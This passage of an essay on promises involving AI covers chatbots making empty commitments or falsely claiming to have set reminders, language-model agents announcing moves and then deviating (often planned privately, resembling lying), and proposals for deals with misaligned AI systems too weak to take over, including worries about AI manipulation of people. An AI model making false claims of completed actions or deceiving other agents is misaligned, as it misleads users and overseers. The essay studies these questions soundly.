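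From this he derives the Downstream Principle. When one agent offers something and another accepts it, the choice lies with the one that accepts. A catcher can let a ball drop, though people tend to think the thrower determines whether it is caught. Burgess applies this to an agent built from a language model, some software tools and a program that coordinates them. The model returns text that recommends an action. The coordinating program is downstream of the model, so it is responsible for deciding whether to act on the recommendation, however bad the recommendation is. It is also responsible for rejecting any false results the tools return. Burgess assigns ultimate responsibility for the agent to its owner, and final responsibility for using the whole chain to the end user, who has usually accepted terms and conditions.

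This is useful for tracing how a decision came about, particularly when several companies have supplied the parts. It is less convincing as a way of assigning blame. A restaurant that serves contaminated food can't excuse itself by saying the diner chose to eat it. Someone who accepts an offer often knows far less than the person who made it, and, as Burgess himself says, the user may have agreed to the terms of service long ago with little thought.

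Burgess concedes that providers remain responsible for serious bugs, and that evidence that somebody ran an agent negligently could shift the balance of blame. He also accepts that where an agent can reason independently, investigators must ask whether its makers promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise. He expects that people may come to treat AI agents first as artefacts, then like minors, and only later as responsible individuals. In his view, courts will still have to settle disputes, although the arbitrator might one day be an AI agent. He leaves it to each society to decide how to do justice in complicated cases.

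Calling a safeguard "reasonable" or its makers "negligent" is a claim about what the makers should have done, whether or not anyone predicted that they would do it. Neither word describes a cause or a level of trust. Burgess describes trust as a running assessment of how satisfactory a relationship has been, and says that a client who has lost trust can watch a provider more closely or switch to another. Those responses suit a payroll program that can choose among backup services. But if an agent breaks into a stranger's computer and destroys her files, she never relied on the agent. Trusting it less will not pay for the repairs, so she needs to know who owes her the money.

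## Promises between people and language-model agents

Suppose Daniel gives up on his neighbours and, on Thursday night, asks a chatbot to remind him at half past five to leave for the airport. The chatbot replies that it will. Unless somebody has connected it to a scheduler, it can't send the reminder, because it does nothing until Daniel next writes to it, and he will be asleep. The payroll program could cope with an unreliable backup service by keeping a record and relying on the service less, but Daniel could do the same with the chatbot only after missing his flight.

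Bergstra and Burgess would say that Daniel should also have considered the chatbot's credibility. But Daniel cannot see the settings that determine whether it can keep such a promise, and its reply reads the same with or without a scheduler.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test for promises like the one Daniel received. They start from Singh's notion of a commitment and specify when the promised action is due. Under their test, a commitment is empty if neither the agent's tools nor the system that runs it could carry out the action at that time.

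- **Capability:** no tool can perform the action, as when an agent without email offers to email a summary.
- **Temporal:** the agent will not be running when the time comes, as in Daniel's case.
- **Agentive:** somebody else would have to act, and the agent has no way of asking them. "A colleague will call you back" is a typical example.

Promises that depend on the user's next message, such as an offer to review a file once the user sends it, do not count, because the agent runs again when the user writes. Tang and colleagues also look for two related failures. In the first, which they call an unanchored promise, an agent has a scheduler and promises a reminder but never uses the scheduler. In the second, the agent says it has already set the reminder when it has not, which is a false statement rather than a promise.

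An ordinary broken promise comes to light only when the promised act is due. But someone who knew how the chatbot was configured could have told Daniel on Thursday night that no reminder was coming.

Tang and colleagues tested four openly available models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) on 293 requests for something to happen later. Of these, 93 asked for reminders, and 50 each asked for monitoring, a call back, later delivery of a document, and remembering something in future conversations. They varied the tools, whether the instructions described what the system could do between messages, and whether the model played a general assistant or a support agent for an energy company. This produced 23,440 responses.

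The general assistants failed in 45.9 per cent of responses when they had no tools and no description. They made an empty commitment in 37.2 per cent of responses and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7 per cent. Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5 per cent, and Ministral 3 the highest, at 59.7 per cent. Adding a scheduler to a few basic tools reduced the overall rate to 14.8 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger commercial model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses without tools, usually because it explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. That figure should be treated with some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the responses, including its own.

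The 45.9 per cent rate is probably also too high, because human annotators sometimes judged a response to be an honest refusal when the automatic grader had marked it as an empty promise. If the grader was wrong in every such case, the rate is still at least 31.5 per cent. Just over half the requests came from templates, and these produced more failures than requests from real voice commands. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, empty promises and false claims appeared in at most about 0.17 per cent of the chatbot's turns, because few users asked for anything to happen later.

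Tang and colleagues tried three separate remedies: a paragraph of facts about what the system could do after the conversation, instructions never to promise a later action without calling the right tool, and a checker that inspected each reply, after which the model had to rewrite the bad ones. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the four smaller models.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of requests the agent could have met, with a scheduler |
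|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best, but it only makes the reply honest. The checker never adds the missing scheduler call, so Daniel would learn that he had to set his own alarm even if the chatbot could have woken him. Someone who thinks a promisor's only duty is to avoid misleading people should be fully satisfied with this remedy, but Daniel, though glad of the honesty, still wouldn't get the reminder he asked for.

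### Announcements that a model could honour

In other experiments, researchers observe whether language models do what they have announced. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, while an expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead. A diner who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one pays a fifth of a $16 bill and comes out $6.80 ahead, while the others drop to $1.80. If everyone does this, each comes out $2 ahead.

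*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this and five other one-round games. On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so in 72.9 per cent of cases where they could gain without making the group worse off, compared with 38.4 per cent of cases where they could gain only at the group's expense.

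Calling these broken promises is a stretch, because the models had not made any. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and their prompt included an instruction to maximise one's own outcome. A person who read "you publicly announced the cheap dish" in such a prompt might also treat the announcement as just a fact about the game. Shi and colleagues report that most models' explanations rarely included any mention of going back on something, but they had asked for only brief reasoning.

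In a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. The same model could keep its word very reliably in one game and hardly ever in another.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
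|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in the private plans. This looks like lying, though a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

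Breaking an announcement did not always leave the other agents worse off. In the Diner's Dilemma, the GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2 each. The Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned almost $3 each.

In Shi and colleagues' mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on earnings and commit nobody. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though the models scored one another's trustworthiness after every round and received those scores before planning again. A practice theorist would say that these groups lacked a shared practice of promising. Researchers also differ over terms. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic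 Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which lets pairs of models exchange messages before each move, explicitly distinguishes these messages from commitments.

### Who promised Daniel a reminder

If Daniel misses his flight, he may say that the chatbot broke its promise. On Raz's definition, the chatbot made a promise only if it communicated an intention to take on an obligation, and it may have no such intentions. Even if it does, it is hard to see what being bound would involve for it. It has no money for another ticket, and if Daniel complains in a new conversation, the system that apologises may have no record of the earlier one. If the provider replaces the model overnight, it is unclear what remains bound.

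These considerations suggest that a chatbot lacks the standing to bind itself, but they are not equally strong. People with no money can make promises, and so can people who are about to lose their memory. Developers could also give a chatbot both a memory and a bank account. It would be harder for them to settle whether it has the right kind of intention.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks cases like Daniel's leave a responsibility gap. Promises create directed obligations, so Daniel looks for someone who owes him in particular. The chatbot is the natural candidate, but it seems unable to be responsible for anything, and nobody else made the promise. According to Löhr, most philosophers who have written on the subject, including Nickel as well as Butlin and Viebahn, fill the gap by treating the chatbot as a proxy through which its owner speaks, so the owner owes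 whatever it promises.

The proxy view is most attractive when a company uses a chatbot to deal with customers. A customer who is told that the team will call back would naturally take that as the company's promise. When Tang and colleagues' models played the energy company's support agent without tools, 27.3 per cent of their commitments were empty because a colleague or team would have had to act. For the general assistant, the figure was 1.3 per cent.

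But the company did not intend to make that promise, and nobody there knows about it. If promisors must intend to bind themselves, as Owens holds, the company has promised nothing. The proxy view fits better with Atiyah's test, which depends on how others could reasonably interpret the promisor's behaviour and so allows accidental promises. Under this test, a company that uses a chatbot to talk to its customers can expect to make quite a few of them.

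Löhr rejects the proxy view because he thinks users cannot make sense of these conversations without attributing commitments to the chatbot itself. He thinks we could either conclude that chatbots do not really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option. If we chose the first, we could use Bergstra and Burgess's vocabulary to describe the reply as a published intention and the missing reminder as a reason to trust the chatbot less. Under either proposal, it remains unsettled who will pay for Daniel's next flight.

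An expectation theorist can say that nobody promised Daniel anything, but the provider is answerable for what it led him to believe. Scanlon's Principle F does not apply, because the provider knew nothing about Daniel and did not set out to assure him. Principle D, which requires only due care, does apply. A short paragraph of facts nearly halved the failures of models without tools, so a provider that omits such a paragraph will find it hard to claim it took due care.

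The two views differ when the provider has been careful and the chatbot still gets something wrong. A proxy theorist will say that the provider promised a reminder and broke its word, while an expectation theorist who relies on Principle D will say that the provider has done nothing wrong.

### A refund from Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a passenger who relied on a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction six days after the first booking. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded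 claims made after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page that explained this policy.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

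Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation; he did not find that it had promised a refund. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. On the proxy view, as in the decision, the chatbot's words count as the airline's own. But the airline's liability depends on its carelessness and Moffatt's reliance, which is much closer to Scanlon's Principle D than to an obligation to keep a promise. On this ground, Moffatt would have lost if Air Canada had taken reasonable care, or if he had disbelieved the chatbot and bought the tickets anyway.

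Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation, which is a reliance measure. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price of the tickets and their price at the bereavement rate. (Without two addition errors in the decision, the difference would have been C$670.88.) But an expectation measure gives the same result, because Moffatt would have gained the same amount if the chatbot's reply had been true.

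Compensation for reliance and compensation for a broken promise would differ if the chatbot had invented a 90 per cent discount. Moffatt might have lost little by relying on it, for instance if every other airline also charged full price, but a promise of the discount would have been worth 90 per cent of the fare. Rivers did not have to consider such a case. He also did not have to decide what a chatbot's explicit promise would commit the airline to, because the reply to Moffatt described a refund procedure.

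### Making promises to AI systems

People can also make promises to AI systems, and some researchers want to make such promises believable. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) considers deals with misaligned systems (those with aims their developers did not intend) that are still too weak to take over. Such a system would agree to be safe and useful for a few years in return for some later benefit.

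An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot sue a developer that breaks its word. Nardo's scheme therefore relies on particular trusted people to receive the money and keep the promise to the system. A similar proposal would set up a foundation whose trustees represent the interests of the systems that make such deals.

Whether the system should cooperate depends on how likely it thinks the humans are to pay. Suppose that rebelling would give it a one in five chance of something it values at 10, which is worth 2 on average, and that the deal offers something it values at 5. The deal is then worth 5 times the chance of payment, so cooperating is better if the system puts that chance above 0.4. This calculation involves only a predictive expectation, and it would work for a system that had no concept of being owed anything.

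The system may struggle to form that expectation, because a developer that controls everything the system reads could show it a forged contract. Mikhail Samin raised this problem in reply to the proposal. Nardo had no clever solution, but answered in part that a developer would find it much harder to deceive a system that can browse the internet freely and, for example, talk to the trustees by video. David Manheim replied that such a system is also harder for humans to monitor.

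Stephen Fowler objected to the whole approach. He argued that if people come to believe they have obligations to AI systems, they give those systems another way to manipulate them, and that the systems that seem to be owed the most may be the most persuasive ones. This is a serious objection to making such promises casually, but a weaker one to a deal with fixed terms, under which trustees pay out only once they judge it safe.

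### What a promisee has to be able to do

A developer could have good reasons to keep such a promise even if it owed the system nothing. Later models may learn from their training data how people treated earlier ones, so breaking a promise could make the next deal harder to reach. Whether the developer would also *wrong* the system depends on what a promisee must be capable of, which the theories disagree about. De Kenessey adds to the requirements in earlier sections that the promisee must be someone with whom one can make a joint decision, because he takes a promise to be a proposal to decide together that the promisor will do something.

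| Account | What it requires of the promisee | What is in doubt for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon's Principle F | Wanting the assurance, believing it and knowing what the promisor intends | Whether the model wants anything, and whether it can tell that the offer is real |
| Thomson's invitation to rely | Accepting the invitation or, on one reading, losing something by relying | Whether anything counts as a loss to the model |
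| Friedrich and Southwood's invitation to trust | Accepting an invitation to have faith in the promisor's character | Whether the model's confidence is more than a forecast |
| Rawls's practice account | Little, since the promisor owes fairness to everyone who maintains the practice | Whether the practice covers promises to machines |
| Owens's authority interest | An interest in having the right to decide what the promisor does | Whether the model has such an interest |
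| Shiffrin's power to promise | Being able to reject the promise or release the promisor | Which running copy of the model may do so |
| Gilbert's joint commitment | Openly expressing readiness to be committed together | Whether the model's words express any such readiness |
| Passi's normative assurance | Accepting, and believing that a breach would wrong it | Whether the model believes this |
| De Kenessey's joint deliberation | Taking part in deciding together | Whether producing suitable replies is enough |

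A language model can receive an offer, reply that it accepts and behave differently afterwards, so it satisfies accounts of promising that require communication more easily than those that require wants or interests. Release from a promise raises a problem that human promisees do not have, because a developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and one copy might waive a payment that the others would have insisted on. The copy that made the deal may also no longer be running when payment is due. Nardo agreed with one commenter that current systems have nothing like the continuity over several years that these deals seem to need.

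The developer could avoid most of these doubts by making its promise to trustees. This would be an ordinary promise to people who want assurance, can believe it and can go to court. The AI system would be in the position of the castaway's sailing club, which stood to benefit from a promise made to somebody else. But the trustees could release the developer, so the system would depend on them not to. Alternatively, the trustees could accept the promise on the system's behalf, as Albrecht thinks a parent can for a baby. The developer would then owe the system itself, which brings back the question of whether anyone can owe it anything.

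### Whether people keep their word to a machine

Nardo now thinks these deals would get most of their credibility from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not from legal or cryptographic devices. If so, the scheme relies on the sense of obligation that Bergstra and Burgess hoped to do without, and it matters whether people feel that obligation towards machines.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarises earlier experiments by Karpus and colleagues, in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Guilt aversion would predict roughly this result if people think a machine cannot be disappointed.

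Their own experiment, with 234 participants at two British universities, was more encouraging. Most participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2. If both players cooperated, each earned 30 points, and if neither did, each earned 17. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. People cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not communicate with the chatbot, and in 84 per cent when they could chat with it once before the first round. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with the chatbot than other participants did with a human partner, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

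Anwar and Georgalos report that when players said they would cooperate if their partner did, they followed through in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. They carried out only half of their threats to punish a partner who defected. These figures combine what people said with what the chatbot said, so they do not show how often people kept their word to the chatbot. When cooperation broke down after a chat, the human usually defected first. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, although it went against nearly all its announcements when it played the Diner's Dilemma with copies of itself.

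People also had a selfish reason to keep their word in this game. If the chatbot would never cooperate again after a defection, someone who always cooperates can expect 30 points a round for an average of five rounds, or 150 in total. Someone who defects from the start can expect 37 points in the first round and then 17 a round for an average of four more, or 105 in total. Vanberg's dictators, by contrast, earned more by breaking their promises and faced no later retaliation from the person they had let down.

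A similar one-round game with a chatbot would be a better test of whether people feel bound. The experimenters would have to decide what happens to the chatbot's share of the money, since a participant who keeps her promise gives up €4 to increase that share. If the money goes to the company that runs the chatbot, or back to the experimenters, she may reasonably wonder whom she would let down by breaking her promise.
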